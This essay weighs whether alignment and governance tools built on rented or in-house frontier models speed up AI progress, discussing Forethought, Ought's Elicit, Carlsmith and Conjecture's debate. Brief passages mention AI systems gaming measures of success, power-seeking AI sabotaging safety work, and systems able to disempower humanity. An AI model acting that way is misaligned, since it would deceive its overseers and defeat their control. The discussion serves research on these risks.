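# Whether Using Frontier AI Models to Build Alignment and Governance Tools Advances AI Capabilities

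## What advancing capabilities means, and who builds on whose models

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. AI governance sets, checks and negotiates rules for those systems. People in both fields now use AI models as tools. Some work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example), and use their employer's models to run experiments, monitor other models and do policy work. Others work at organisations that train no large models, so they rent access to a lab's model and write software around it. The result may be an alignment tool, which helps people find, understand or correct where AI systems depart from their developers' intentions, or a governance tool, which helps with tasks such as comparing policies, forecasting or verifying a treaty.

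Many people in AI alignment and governance fear that AI is growing more capable faster than anyone is learning to control it. They think a tool that speeds up AI progress may do harm, whatever its makers intended. Outside organisations often reply that they don't advance capabilities because they don't change the models. Whether that is right depends on what "advancing capabilities" means, and people use the phrase in at least three ways.

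### Models, systems and scaffolds

A model is the trained network. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews hundreds of academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture. The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers learned during training, and the architecture is the arrangement of calculations that uses them. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, and gives user interfaces and content filters as examples of components outside the model.

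An application is a product or tool that calls an existing model without retraining it. It usually does so through an API, a paid interface that lets outside software send requests to a lab's model. The lab runs the model on its own computers and returns the answer, and the weights stay with the lab. In its glossary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a firm that builds applications a "downstream AI developer", but the term also covers people who make new models from existing ones.

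Users often reach a model through a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives the model tools or memory, lets it make several attempts, or divides up the task. The glossary gives the simple example of a calculator app that helps a system with mathematics. A larger scaffold might ask the model for a plan, send each step back as a separate request, run the code the model writes, return the error messages to it and keep the best of five attempts, all without changing the model's weights.

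Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on additional data, to suit it to a task or make it more useful in general. Where a lab sells fine-tuning as a service, someone renting the model can have its weights changed without ever holding a copy of them.

Elicitation means getting a model to show abilities it already has, by prompting, scaffolding or light training. The term is hard to apply because it assumes we can distinguish an ability the model already had from one the software supplied. If a model is bad at long multiplication but its scaffold includes a calculator, the system multiplies well, yet it would be odd to call this elicitation, since the ability came from the calculator.

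That leaves capability. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the range of tasks that an AI system can perform and how competently it performs them. The definition is about the system. The same report has a term, "inference-time enhancements", for techniques that improve a system's performance after its initial training without changing the underlying model. On these definitions capability can go up while the model stays the same. (The vocabulary is not tidy even there: at one point the report lists fine-tuning among these enhancements, next to scaffolding and prompting.)

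Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components of their system had elicited the behaviour. One conviction is weak evidence about AI progress, but if developers are responsible for the harm that their software draws out of a model, they seem equally responsible for the extra ability it draws out.

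### Three senses of "advancing capabilities"

In the narrowest sense, advancing capabilities means changing a model's weights so that the model itself can do more. Training a larger network does this, and so does fine-tuning an existing one on worked solutions to programming problems.

People also use "advancing capabilities" to mean making a deployed system able to do more, whether or not its weights change. A team advances capabilities in this sense if it gives a rented model a search engine and a way to check its own answers, and the resulting system finishes tasks that the model alone fails. How large such gains are and how long they last are empirical questions.

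In the widest sense, someone advances capabilities if more capable AI systems exist sooner than they would have without that person's work. Suppose a lab releases a model in May instead of June because a tool saved its engineers a month. The toolmakers brought that model forward by a month, though they never worked on it. Work can also greatly increase what a system can do while barely changing when that capability arrives. If a start-up publishes an impressive scaffold one week before three competitors would have published the same thing, it has moved the date by only about a week.

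The worry about risk is that time will run out, so it depends on when more capable models arrive. An organisation that says "we do not improve the model" is denying only that it changes the weights. That denial is true of every customer who only sends requests through an API, including one whose product helps engineers train the next model. The organisation's system may still do things that the bare model cannot, and its work may still help more capable models arrive earlier.

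### Four routes that leave the weights alone

A tool could speed up progress, without anyone on its team altering a weight, in four ways:

- Through money: its makers pay a lab for access, and those payments, together with the interest that successful applications arouse in investors, help to fund the next model.
- Through feedback: techniques that the makers discover, or data that their users generate, reach the developers of models, who put them to use in later ones.
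- Through research use: people who work on capabilities take up the tool, or the results that others obtained with it, in their own research.
- Through clearance: a safety result removes an obstacle that would have held a lab back, and the lab trains or deploys a model sooner.

None of these routes requires bad faith. A route can also exist and have little effect. One small customer's bill, for instance, may be too small a share of a lab's income to matter. Clearance is the most awkward of the four because its effect grows as the safety work improves. For example, a method that actually stopped a model from deceiving its operators would be a reason to release that model.

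### Three invented tools

Three made-up cases help to keep the routes apart.

Tool A runs on a rented model and compares AI policies for regulators. For example, a civil servant drafting a rule on incident reporting can ask how other jurisdictions define a serious incident, and the tool finds the clauses, sets them side by side and marks the differences.

Tool B is a literature assistant for alignment researchers, also built on a rented model. It searches papers, summarises methods, points out where results conflict and suggests what to test next.

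Agent C works inside a frontier lab. A researcher asks whether the lab's newest model behaves differently when it appears to be being tested. The agent designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it on the model and reports the results.

| Route | A: policy comparison | B: literature assistant | C: alignment agent inside a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Open: the makers pay for API use | Open: the makers pay for API use | Open only through investors: the lab pays no outside supplier for the model |
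| Feedback | Narrow: legal comparison teaches a lab little about training models | Open if the makers publish their methods or the lab may learn from users' requests | Wide open: the lab holds the agent, its records and the model |
| Research use | Almost closed | Open: capability researchers can ask it questions too | Wide open: the agent can run other experiments |
| Clearance | Almost closed, unless labs use it to meet legal duties faster | Open at one remove, through what its users discover | Wide open: results go straight to the people who decide on training and release |

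Tool A comes out best, but its result in the last row depends on who buys it. If regulators buy it, it may well slow deployment by helping them write effective rules. But a lab's compliance staff could use the same software to get a product approved in a new market a few weeks earlier.

The problem with tool B is that alignment and capability researchers draw on much of the same literature, so a good summary of how reinforcement learning (training by reward) shapes a model's behaviour is useful to both. The makers can restrict who uses the tool, but not what readers do with the papers its users publish.

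Agent C could advance capabilities by every route, at least partly. An agent that can design and run an alignment experiment can probably do the same for an experiment on training efficiency. That would be AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces the next AI systems. C's makers may also lack the narrow defence that the makers of A and B have, because some alignment experiments consist of fine-tuning the model under study. If the lab then uses the changed weights in its product, the work has changed the model too.

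### Where the worry came from

The underlying idea predates language models. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom argued that no ban on a commercially attractive technology can be fully enforced, and that with a technology like self-replicating nanobots, a single breach could end humanity. But he thought people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development": slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, that meant developing vaccines, sensors and protective gear ahead of biological weapons. He considered a development that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a country "we identify as responsible" has it, in which case it is an advantage.

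Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth promoting included superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, although differential development is now sometimes cited against speeding up AI. He granted that superintelligence had dangers, but thought that humanity would have to face them eventually, and that an early superintelligence would shorten the period in which people could attack with nanotechnology and no defences existed. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people today would put superintelligence on that list, and objects that it might help attackers more. His larger complaint is that the category is hard to apply. He reports that well-informed people call the same technology, such as brain-computer interfaces, "obviously" defensive or "obviously" offensive, and he shows how even a missile shield or a vaccine can help an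 attacker. He does not reject the idea, but he wants independent people to keep re-examining each judgement. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues are more hopeful in *Differential technology development*. They suggest that governments and philanthropic funders consider the idea in research funding and regulation, and name AI and synthetic biology as fields where it may be particularly promising.

By Nielsen's reasoning, a tool is not defensive just because it has "alignment" in its name. Under Bostrom's scheme, a literature assistant that helped alignment and capability research equally would be neutral at best.

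*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) turned the worry into something researchers could test. A researcher can raise a model's score on a safety measure either by improving that score alone or by making the whole model more capable, which raises the safety score along with everything else. The paper calls the general gain in the second case a capabilities externality, a side effect of work done for safety. For example, a model can become more truthful by getting more facts right, which is a gain in capability, or by becoming more honest and better calibrated, so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Training on what users prefer is another example, because users prefer smarter models.

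Their remedy was for researchers to report both how far a method improves its safety goal and how it affects general capabilities. They suggested stand-ins for general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, or reward in Atari games. They tried this on anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image models tended to be better at this task, so a method that only raised accuracy made a model no safer than it would have become by default. Other methods met the proposed standard because they improved detection without substantially raising accuracy.

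Hendrycks and Mazeika also considered two justifications for advancing capabilities. The first was that a team with the purest motives should race ahead of its competitors, which is close to Bostrom's exception for responsible countries. They thought it highly dubious that anyone could reliably keep such a lead, and not clear that this would be the best use of resources even if someone could. The second was that some safety problems can't be studied without more capable models. They answered that safety researchers could let the rest of the field develop those models and use them once they were available.

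The makers of tool B roughly follow this advice, since they wait for a lab to train a better model and then rent it. But Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote their test for methods that alter a model, which tool B does not do. An ImageNet score would not measure the money paid to a lab, or the help a capability researcher gets from using the tool to find out which training method worked best. The nearest equivalent test for tool B would be to time alignment researchers and capability researchers at their work, with and without the tool.

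## The case that such tools add little, or give back more than they add

People who build alignment and governance tools on rented models defend them with two claims, and often shift from one to the other. The strong claim is that an application built on an unchanged model adds nothing significant to AI progress. The weak claim is that it adds something, but does enough good to outweigh the harm. If the strong claim is true, there is no harm to weigh, but defending the weak claim takes much more work because it requires estimating and comparing the harm and the benefit.

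Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt defend versions of both arguments in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) and *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress. They think AI progress is the greatest source of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) today, and that certain AI applications would help people cope with it. Some would help people understand what is happening (forecasting, fact-checking), some would help them coordinate (negotiation, treaty verification), and others would target a particular danger (automated alignment research, screening for pandemic pathogens). They suggest that perhaps 30% of people in the existential risk field should focus on such applications now. The first appendix responds to the worry that building these tools on that scale would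 speed up AI.

### The strong claim

Spelled out, the strong claim runs like this:

1. The tool calls an existing model and leaves its weights alone.
2. The tool's subject is peripheral to AI progress, so it doesn't help anyone to build better models.
3. The tool can therefore change when more capable AI arrives only by stirring up hype and investment, which brings the date forward, or by drawing talented people away from other AI work, which pushes it back.
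4. The net effect of hype and lost talent is very small.
5. So the tool adds nothing that matters.

Forethought concludes that peripheral applications, such as automated negotiation, are likely to have a very small net effect on timelines. They don't say the effect is zero, and they don't extend the argument to every application.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that the tools' subject is peripheral to AI development. It hardly depends on the premise that the weights are unchanged, which outside organisations like to quote. Forethought's reasoning never mentions weights. A customer can help engineers train the next model without changing any weights, while a firm that fine-tunes a small model on divorce settlements has almost no effect on AI progress, because its subject is far from AI development.

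One way to judge whether a tool is peripheral is by how little it helps with AI R&D (machine-learning research and engineering, and chip design). In a separate note on international AI projects, which it presents as unfinished work, Forethought singles out the ability to do AI R&D as the most worrying capability. It argues that progress probably becomes extremely fast once AI can do all of that work. It recommends that governments encourage AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, making agreements and teaching. By this standard, the policy-comparison tool is clearly peripheral, the literature assistant is only partly so, and the agent that runs alignment experiments is not, even though automated alignment research is on Forethought's own list of promising applications. The strong claim is therefore hardest to make for the tools that people worried about alignment most want.

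A tool can change AI timelines through what people do with it, as well as through hype and talent, even if its subject has nothing to do with machine learning. Forethought wants negotiation software partly because it could help labs and nations agree on alternatives to racing. If it worked, more capable AI would arrive later, and the delay could be far larger than any effect a start-up has by hiring engineers. But the same software could also help a lab close a deal for chips or electricity, which could speed up AI development.

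The premise that hype has little effect is weaker than it looks. In a podcast interview about the paper, the host suggested that hype is an underrated driver of technical progress, and that starting a bubble around a useful application could have a lot of leverage. Vaintrob found this plausible and mentioned conferences, prizes and early prototypes as ways to do it. (She posted the transcript as a rough draft and warned that her thinking had changed slightly since.) If hype can speed up negotiation tools, it may also help advance the models they run on. The two views are compatible if most of the money that negotiation tools attract goes to other negotiation tools, and only a little reaches the labs through API fees or general enthusiasm. That is probably true for one small product, though Forethought gives no estimate.

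An organisation building these tools should not claim much credit for drawing talent away from AI labs. If a machine-learning engineer joins a negotiation start-up instead of a lab, the lab may slow slightly, but it can hire the next engineer on its list. A diplomat who joins the start-up would not have trained models anyway.

### The weak claim

The weak claim grants the effect and argues about its size:

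1. The tool, or the work people do with it, makes more capable AI arrive somewhat sooner.
2. That is a cost, because the world has less time to prepare.
3. Having the tool earlier also reduces risk.
4. The reduction in risk is larger than the cost.
5. So people should build the tool.

Forethought applies this reasoning to applications with spillovers, such as automated research in one field that helps automate research in another. It compares the expected benefit of having the application earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if nobody pursued it and AI arrived later.

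The argument depends on the benefit being larger than the harm, and Forethought estimates neither. Suppose a literature assistant reaches alignment researchers six months before anything similar would have, but also helps capability researchers enough to bring the next generation of models forward by three days. Its makers have to judge whether six months of faster alignment work is worth losing three days in which legislators, safety teams and everyone else could prepare. Most people who care about alignment would say yes, but many of them would say no if the loss were three months. Makers who can't tell whether the loss is closer to three days or three months don't know whether the weak claim is true of their tool.

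Forethought thinks small gains in time can be valuable because the order in which capabilities arrive matters. If a system for detecting engineered viruses was due a month after AI that can help design them, bringing the detector forward by two months would make it arrive first. Forethought expects that extra effort could bring the most commercially attractive applications forward by only weeks or months, but neglected ones by many months or even years. However, a spillover that speeds up the wrong research by a few weeks could put a dangerous capability ahead of its safeguard.

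Forethought adds that the benefits of a tool will probably sometimes outweigh the harm of hastening AI, however bad someone thinks that harm is. It also expects that forgoing such tools will do more harm as AI does more of the world's important work. Both points are reasonable, but a team can't use them to determine whether its own tool is worth building. The note on international projects says it could well be worth increasing the risk from dangerous capabilities "a little" for the sake of helpful ones, but it also doesn't specify how large an increase would be acceptable.

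Some people deny that hastening AI is harmful. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends acceleration largely because he expects AI to bring billions of people alive today faster medical progress, far greater prosperity and more varied products. For him, a spillover into capability work would count in a tool's favour. Weighing a tool's benefits against that spillover is difficult only for people who fear that AI will arrive too early, and those are the people who tend to build alignment tools.

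The comparison is also less reliable when a tool's makers do it themselves. Forethought prefers speeding up good applications to slowing down bad ones, partly because a team can start without consensus and makes fewer enemies than a team that tries to stop others. Vaintrob points out that this freedom calls for some care because of the "unilateralist's curse". When many groups could each take a step alone, the group that most overestimates the step's value is the most likely to take it, so the step happens more often than it would if the groups pooled their judgement. A tool's makers are usually more optimistic about it than anyone else, so their judgement that its benefits outweigh its harms should count for less than that of an outsider with the same information.

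### Ought and the proportionality argument

Ought, a non-profit machine-learning lab, made the weak claim in 2022 about Elicit, a research assistant it was building that used language models to help people review empirical literature. About 1,500 people used Elicit each month when Ought described its plans on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about existential risk.

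Elicit breaks a question into steps that a person can check. For example, the steps for finding out whether a study was double-blind might be to identify whether there was a placebo, which paragraphs mention one, and whether participants knew which group they were in. Ought called this supervising the process. The alternative was to train a system end to end on whether its final results were good, but Ought feared that a powerful system trained that way would learn to game the measure of success.

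A commenter asked whether Ought worried about making careless or less altruistic organisations more competent. Ought addressed this together with the concern about speeding up capabilities. It expected Elicit to reduce existential risk overall, even with a "non-zero contribution to ML capabilities", by causing more and better thinking about risk and by shifting machine learning towards methods that are easier to align.

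Ought then argued that anyone who worries that Elicit will speed up capabilities a lot must think it is very useful, and that such a useful tool should also be very useful in other fields, including AI safety. A larger harm would therefore come with a larger benefit. To shift the balance further towards benefit, Ought promised to concentrate on safety researchers, especially those doing conceptual work, but admitted that it was not yet doing this very well. It also said that it favoured more altruistic people when deciding whom to work with and give access to, and that it monitored use.

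The commenter remained a little uneasy, writing that important actors rarely care enough about such risks, even ones as predictable as pandemics, so better planning might not make many of them more careful. Ought replied that this was only its current guess, and that it would study Elicit's effects and adjust its plans if the downsides turned out to outweigh the benefits. That is more candid than a flat denial, since Ought named a downside and said it might change course. But it never said what evidence would show that the downsides were greater, so outsiders could not have held it to the promise.

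Anyone who makes a general research tool can use the proportionality argument, so it is worth testing. It works well against someone who thinks, without being able to say why, that Elicit is powerful in capability research but useless in safety research. But it doesn't show that the tool does more good than harm.

Suppose an assistant saves 100 safety researchers and 1,000 capability researchers two hours each per week. The headcounts are invented, but Ought's chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, reported that Elicit's users said it saved them about one to two hours. Safety research gains 200 hours a week and capability research gains 2,000. If the assistant saves twice as much time, they gain 400 and 4,000. Harm and benefit rise together, as Ought said they would, but the ratio stays at ten to one and the difference grows from 1,800 hours to 3,600.

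In symbols, let *u* be how useful the tool is, *s* the good that each unit of usefulness does through safety work, and *c* the harm each unit does through capability work. The net effect is *u*(*s* − *c*). Increasing *u* makes the net effect larger in size but doesn't change whether it is good or bad.

Counting hours is a crude measure. An hour of work in a small field may be worth more than an hour in a crowded one, where someone else would soon have had the same idea. If each safety hour were worth more than ten capability hours, the hypothetical assistant would add more to safety than to capabilities.

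One could instead compare the speed-ups as percentages. If everyone in both fields works 5% faster, results that would have taken 100 weeks take about 95 and arrive in the same order, so safety loses no ground to capabilities. But a legislature working at its old pace has about five fewer weeks to pass a law, so equal speed-ups are harmless only if nothing outside research needs that time.

The proportionality argument also fails if capability work suits the tool better. Developers find it easier to improve a tool on tasks where someone can check the answer. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that a lot of alignment research looks to him like normal science, in which researchers can test their ideas by experiment. Conceptual research has no such test and relies on "just thinking about it", and he considers humanity's record of progress there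 much weaker. Ought had promised to support conceptual research in particular, where it is hardest to tell whether a tool works well. That choice may still have been sensible, since conceptual work on alignment probably overlaps less with capability research, but it meant accepting a smaller or less certain benefit to reduce the spillover.

Elicit's early successes seem to have had little to do with AI safety or AI capabilities. In Ought's *AMA*, an "ask me anything" session in August 2022, staff mentioned users who had refined a dissertation proposal, answered a last-minute request for peer review, prepared an investor presentation, and found carbon measures for a forest-restoration grant.

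The benefit that Ought expected from changing how people build AI doesn't depend on who uses Elicit, but it was likely to come with some gain in capability. Ought wanted to use Elicit to prove that there was a better way to solve certain complex tasks, and hoped that others would adopt the method out of self-interest rather than because it was safe. Labs will do that only if the method makes their systems work at least as well or more cheaply. The gain in capability might still have been worth accepting if labs would otherwise have made the same gain with a method that was harder to check.

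By the time of the AMA, Ought's tool Elicit had about 10,000 monthly users. Yonatan Cale, a software developer, asked whether a tool for open-ended reasoning could also be used for persuasion or military robotics. Ought answered that every tool has some use outside its central purpose, but is unlikely to be as useful there as a tool made for the job. Cale agreed in general, but said that supporting high-quality reasoning was close to the most general purpose anyone could choose. Cale's argument was stronger, because it is hard to think of any research that falls outside the central purpose of a reasoning assistant. Ought accepted that misuse was a concern and said it could monitor and restrict use.

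Cale also asked whether Ought believed it was not advancing capabilities relevant to AGI, meaning AI as able as people across most tasks. Ought replied only that its case for alignment did not rest on Elicit merely giving advice. Another participant, Lorenzo Buonanno, then asked what Ought thought about speeding up technology in general, and whether it thought Elicit would "not speed up AGI capabilities research in a meaningful way". Ought did not answer in the thread, and no answer appears in *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*, the forum's list of comments by Ought's co-founder. The lack of an answer is weak evidence of anything, because the thread was busy and especially because Ought had addressed the same worry under its earlier post. But that earlier concession, together with the proportionality argument, was the fullest answer Ought gave in either discussion.

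### "Someone else would have built it"

Toolmakers can also argue that their work makes little difference because a competitor would soon have built the same thing. Forethought treats this as a problem for people who want to do good by building tools. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. If a charity invests in an application, companies may invest less in it, so that progress returns to where it would have been. As AI automates software development, copying the charity's work may become trivially easy. New technology can also make a tool irrelevant, as deep learning did to earlier translation software.

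Forethought answers that a temporary lead can be worth having if it comes at a crucial time or if it compounds. Vaintrob gives the example of treaty-negotiation tools that get their next improvement a month early. She thinks that month could matter a great deal during a period of very fast progress, even if the next general model then makes the work obsolete. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* makes a similar case for investing in tools that improve understanding before automation makes them cheap.

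Replaceability reduces the harm a tool's makers are responsible for as well as the benefit. Take the invented assistant again, which saves safety researchers 200 hours a week and capability researchers 2,000. If a rival would have released the same product twelve weeks later, its makers are responsible for 2,400 hours of extra safety work and 24,000 of extra capability work. If the rival would have taken two years, the figures are 20,800 and 208,000. The ratio of capability work to safety work is ten to one in both cases. An organisation can therefore use replaceability to argue that it makes little difference, but not that it does more good than harm. It also can't give its funders and its critics different estimates of how likely others are to build the tool.

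Forethought advises teams to look for applications that the market neglects, because a head start lasts longer there. A team that follows this advice can take more credit for its tool's benefits, but it can no longer argue that someone else would soon have built the tool anyway. If the tool helps capability researchers, it may do so years before anyone else's would have.

The prospect that someone else would build a tool anyway reduces the harm and the benefit of building it equally only if their version would be much the same, and sometimes it would not be. Suppose an alignment assistant contains a general trick for making a model check its own work, and a collection of worked examples of good alignment research. Commercial developers might find the trick within weeks, but it might be years before anyone else assembled the examples. In that case, most of the harm would soon have happened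 without the tool but most of the benefit would not, so the argument favours building it.

Forethought leans towards this kind of work and suggests that high-quality datasets will outlast scaffolding written for one model. But it wants those datasets partly so that developers can train and fine-tune models on them, and a team whose examples are used that way can no longer say that its work leaves models unchanged.

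The replacement might also be a worse product, perhaps from a company that sells to every lab and has no interest in alignment. Reaching the market first could then do some good, as long as the careful team keeps its market and its restrictions. This is a small-scale version of the argument for racing ahead with good motives, which Hendrycks and Mazeika found dubious.

### Using AI labour because everyone else will

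Carlsmith (2025) develops the weak claim furthest in *AI for AI safety*. He calls for using future AI labour to improve how well civilisation handles the alignment problem, without waiting for human researchers to make a radical breakthrough. He describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help people build more capable AI systems. In the safety loop, AI systems that people can use safely help them make more capable systems safe, judge how dangerous a development is, and hold development back when necessary. He wants the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or restrain it.

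His argument assumes that AI labour will speed up capability research enormously. If safety research still relies mainly on human labour, it will fall behind, and developers will probably soon have systems too capable for anyone to control unless they show a great deal of restraint. So safety research needs AI labour too. He writes that refusing to use it would slow down the safety-relevant parts of the economy relative to the rest, which is the opposite of differential development.

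This changes what a tool should be compared with. Forethought compares having the tool with the delay that would come from not pursuing it. Carlsmith expects capability researchers to use AI labour whatever safety researchers do, so abstaining would cause little delay and sacrifice a lot of safety work. This applies the replaceability argument to a whole field. But he also worries that developers left to themselves will devote too little AI labour to safety, which would make the safety work less replaceable than the capabilities work.

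The argument is convincing for general tools that capability researchers already have, such as coding assistants, because an alignment researcher who refuses to use one does nothing to slow capability researchers down. It is less convincing for new tools. If a team invents an agent that designs and runs experiments much better than existing ones, it may be the first to give capability researchers such an agent.

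Carlsmith's plan also depends on restraint. He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to radically improve safety work but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions around them. One version of the strategy is to reach this zone, stay there as long as possible and do a huge amount of safety work with AI. He concedes that there may be no such zone, or that developers may pass through it too quickly to benefit. He also expects that systems in this zone could drive rapid capability progress if used for that. Anyone who cites him in favour of building alignment agents without mentioning restraint omits the step that is supposed to keep the capability loop in check.

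His three main objections to his own proposal concern the benefit:

- People may be unable to judge whether AI systems are doing good safety work, and so fail to get it from them.
- AI systems that seek power may sabotage safety work in particular.
- Systems capable enough to help may already be capable enough to disempower humanity.

If any of these arguments is right, the weak claim could be false for advanced research agents even if the agents did nothing to advance capabilities. The arguments are much weaker when applied to a program that finds clauses in incident-reporting rules, because a civil servant can check its output against the text.

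Carlsmith's more practical worry, which is harder for current toolmakers to avoid, is that the abilities needed for automated safety work may arrive much later than those needed to automate capability research. Tools built in the meantime would then help capability researchers first, and the proportionality argument would fail during the period when a lead matters most. He adds in a footnote that work on AI for safety may itself accelerate capabilities and may give people an excuse for dangerous development, and that some of it may come too early to be useful.

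One commenter objected to the way Carlsmith separates the level of capability that developers have reached from the level they can handle safely. The commenter wrote that the separation would be justified if most interventions affected only one of the two, but that this seemed false. Carlsmith agreed that the two are not independent but still found the distinction natural. The objection is serious for a toolmaker because an agent that runs experiments can raise both levels at once, and Carlsmith's framework doesn't show which one it will raise more.

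## The case that they add to progress and should be held to a high bar

Some critics think that defences like these put the burden of proof on the wrong side. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI alignment company Conjecture tells people who put the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI above 10% that speeding up public progress towards AGI is "obviously bad". Conjecture accepts that extreme circumstances might call for it, as they might call for theft. But most people wouldn't steal on the strength of a merely plausible argument, and Conjecture wants the argument for speeding up AI to be overwhelming.

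The 10% figure doesn't establish this alone. If AGI would be equally dangerous whenever it arrived, bringing it forward wouldn't add to the danger. Conjecture also needs the premise that people would use extra time to make AGI safer. Anyone who builds alignment tools presumably accepts that, and it makes even small changes in timing expensive. Suppose that losing a month of preparation raises the probability of human extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 800,000 lives, or roughly 27,000 for each day. The probability is invented, but someone who finds it believable can't call a few days negligible. (One reader of the post objected that war, nuclear terrorism and engineered diseases might make a world without AGI more dangerous still, in which case delay costs lives too.)

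People inside the labs can share Conjecture's premise. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger works at a lab anyway, so accepting that estimate doesn't settle what a person should do.

Conjecture wants a high bar partly because it thinks people will find arguments for capability work too easily, because investors, journals and colleagues reward that work far more than they reward alignment. A single group can also push ahead without anyone's agreement, which is the unilateralist's curse again. Rohin Shah, who has worked on alignment at DeepMind, disagreed in the thread under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. He said he had not met the incentives Conjecture described, and predicted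 that many alignment researchers feel discomfort about contributing to the problem and pressure from their peers to avoid capability work. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a start-up raising venture capital for an alignment tool fits Conjecture's description better than a salaried researcher does.

Conjecture added in the thread that it worried less about the side effects of safety work than about deliberate capability work that people justify as good for alignment. Its criticism therefore applies directly to a team that builds a stronger general agent because alignment researchers will need one, but not to a team whose tool compares incident-reporting rules, unless someone can show that the tool speeds up capability progress.

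### "Others would do it anyway"

A team can use replaceability as an excuse only if others would soon do the same work, and Conjecture doubts that they would. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, had argued that other methods worked nearly as well and that somebody would have developed it anyway. Conjecture replied that markets find such methods quickly only when competition is heavy. It said that few people worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and that they were under little commercial pressure before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

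Conjecture's argument has some historical support. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, yet Google's leaders didn't combine the company's efforts on one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. But the argument has weakened since 2023, because the heavy competition that Conjecture said was missing now exists, at least for commercially useful tools.

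Conjecture also argued that small gains compound. It drew AI capability as an exponential curve, raised the curve a little at an early date, and showed the new curve reaching a lethal level much sooner. Shah answered that the supposedly small rise equaled the progress everyone else would make in a third to a half of the remaining time.

He was right about the mathematics. If capability *C* grows in proportion to itself, so that d*C*/d*t* = *kC*, then raising it by a fraction *ε* moves the whole curve forward by ln(1 + *ε*)/*k* years. If capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 10%, every later milestone arrives about 50 days sooner, whether the discovery comes ten years before AGI or one. Conjecture replied that the graph was only meant to illustrate compounding, and gave another example, in which a discovery attracts $2 billion of extra investment that then grows by 20%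 a year. After ten years the extra sum is about $12 billion. However, the date of AGI depends on when total investment passes some threshold, and an earlier discovery doesn't necessarily bring that date further forward just because the extra investment has longer to grow.

Another participant suggested that the conclusion might hold under hyperbolic growth, in which greater capability speeds up progress, for example because AI does more of the research. If d*C*/d*t* = *kC*², a 10% improvement removes one-eleventh of the time left, which is a year if eleven years remain but only a month if eleven months remain. The same proportional gain therefore does more harm early on, as Conjecture feared. One can still measure the harm by Shah's rule, which is to estimate how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same gain.

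Conjecture's remaining objection is that if every alignment researcher reasoned this way, their small accelerations would add up. If 100 teams each brought AGI forward by one day, each could truthfully call its own effect tiny, but together they would bring it forward by more than three months. The benefits add up as well, so the teams aren't necessarily doing net harm, but someone needs to estimate the effect of the whole field.

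### Putting numbers on the side effects

The thread contains such an estimate. It appears to be Christiano's, as do several other long replies, one of which defends the passages that Conjecture quoted from him. He proposed three quantities:

- *A* is the number of people working on existential safety as a share of all AI researchers. He suggested 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety work.
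- *B* is how much these people speed up capabilities when they choose projects without regard to side effects, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- *C* is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. He guessed 10.

The cost of careless safety research, as a share of its benefit, is then *A* × *B* × *C*, or between 1% and 10%.

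For example, if safety researchers make up 10% of the field, a month of their work on capabilities would add about a tenth of a month's progress. Their safety work adds a tenth of that as a side effect, which is a hundredth of a month, or about seven hours. Each hour of lost time does ten times as much harm as an hour of safety progress does good, so the month's safety work does ten times as much good as harm. If they make up 1% of the field, it does a hundred times as much good as harm.

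*C* is so large because losing time sets back other work as well as safety research. Christiano assumed that safety research is one of about ten kinds of work that matter similarly for reducing risk. If AGI arrives a month early, all ten lose a month.

Critics would mostly change *B*. Christiano said that others in the safety community seemed to put it at about 100%, and often at ten times the effect of direct capability work when they had good alignment research in mind. That isn't absurd: one alignment idea that makes models much more useful could do more for capabilities than a year of routine engineering. With *C* still at 10, the cost as a share of the benefit becomes:

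| Value of *B* | If *A* is 1% | If *A* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of direct capability work | 1% | 10% |
| 100% of direct capability work | 10% | 100% |
| Ten times direct capability work | 100% | 1,000% |

If *B* were 100%, safety research would do as much harm as good. Christiano accepted that side effects would then be worth thinking about, and that at 1,000% they would be a major consideration in choosing projects.

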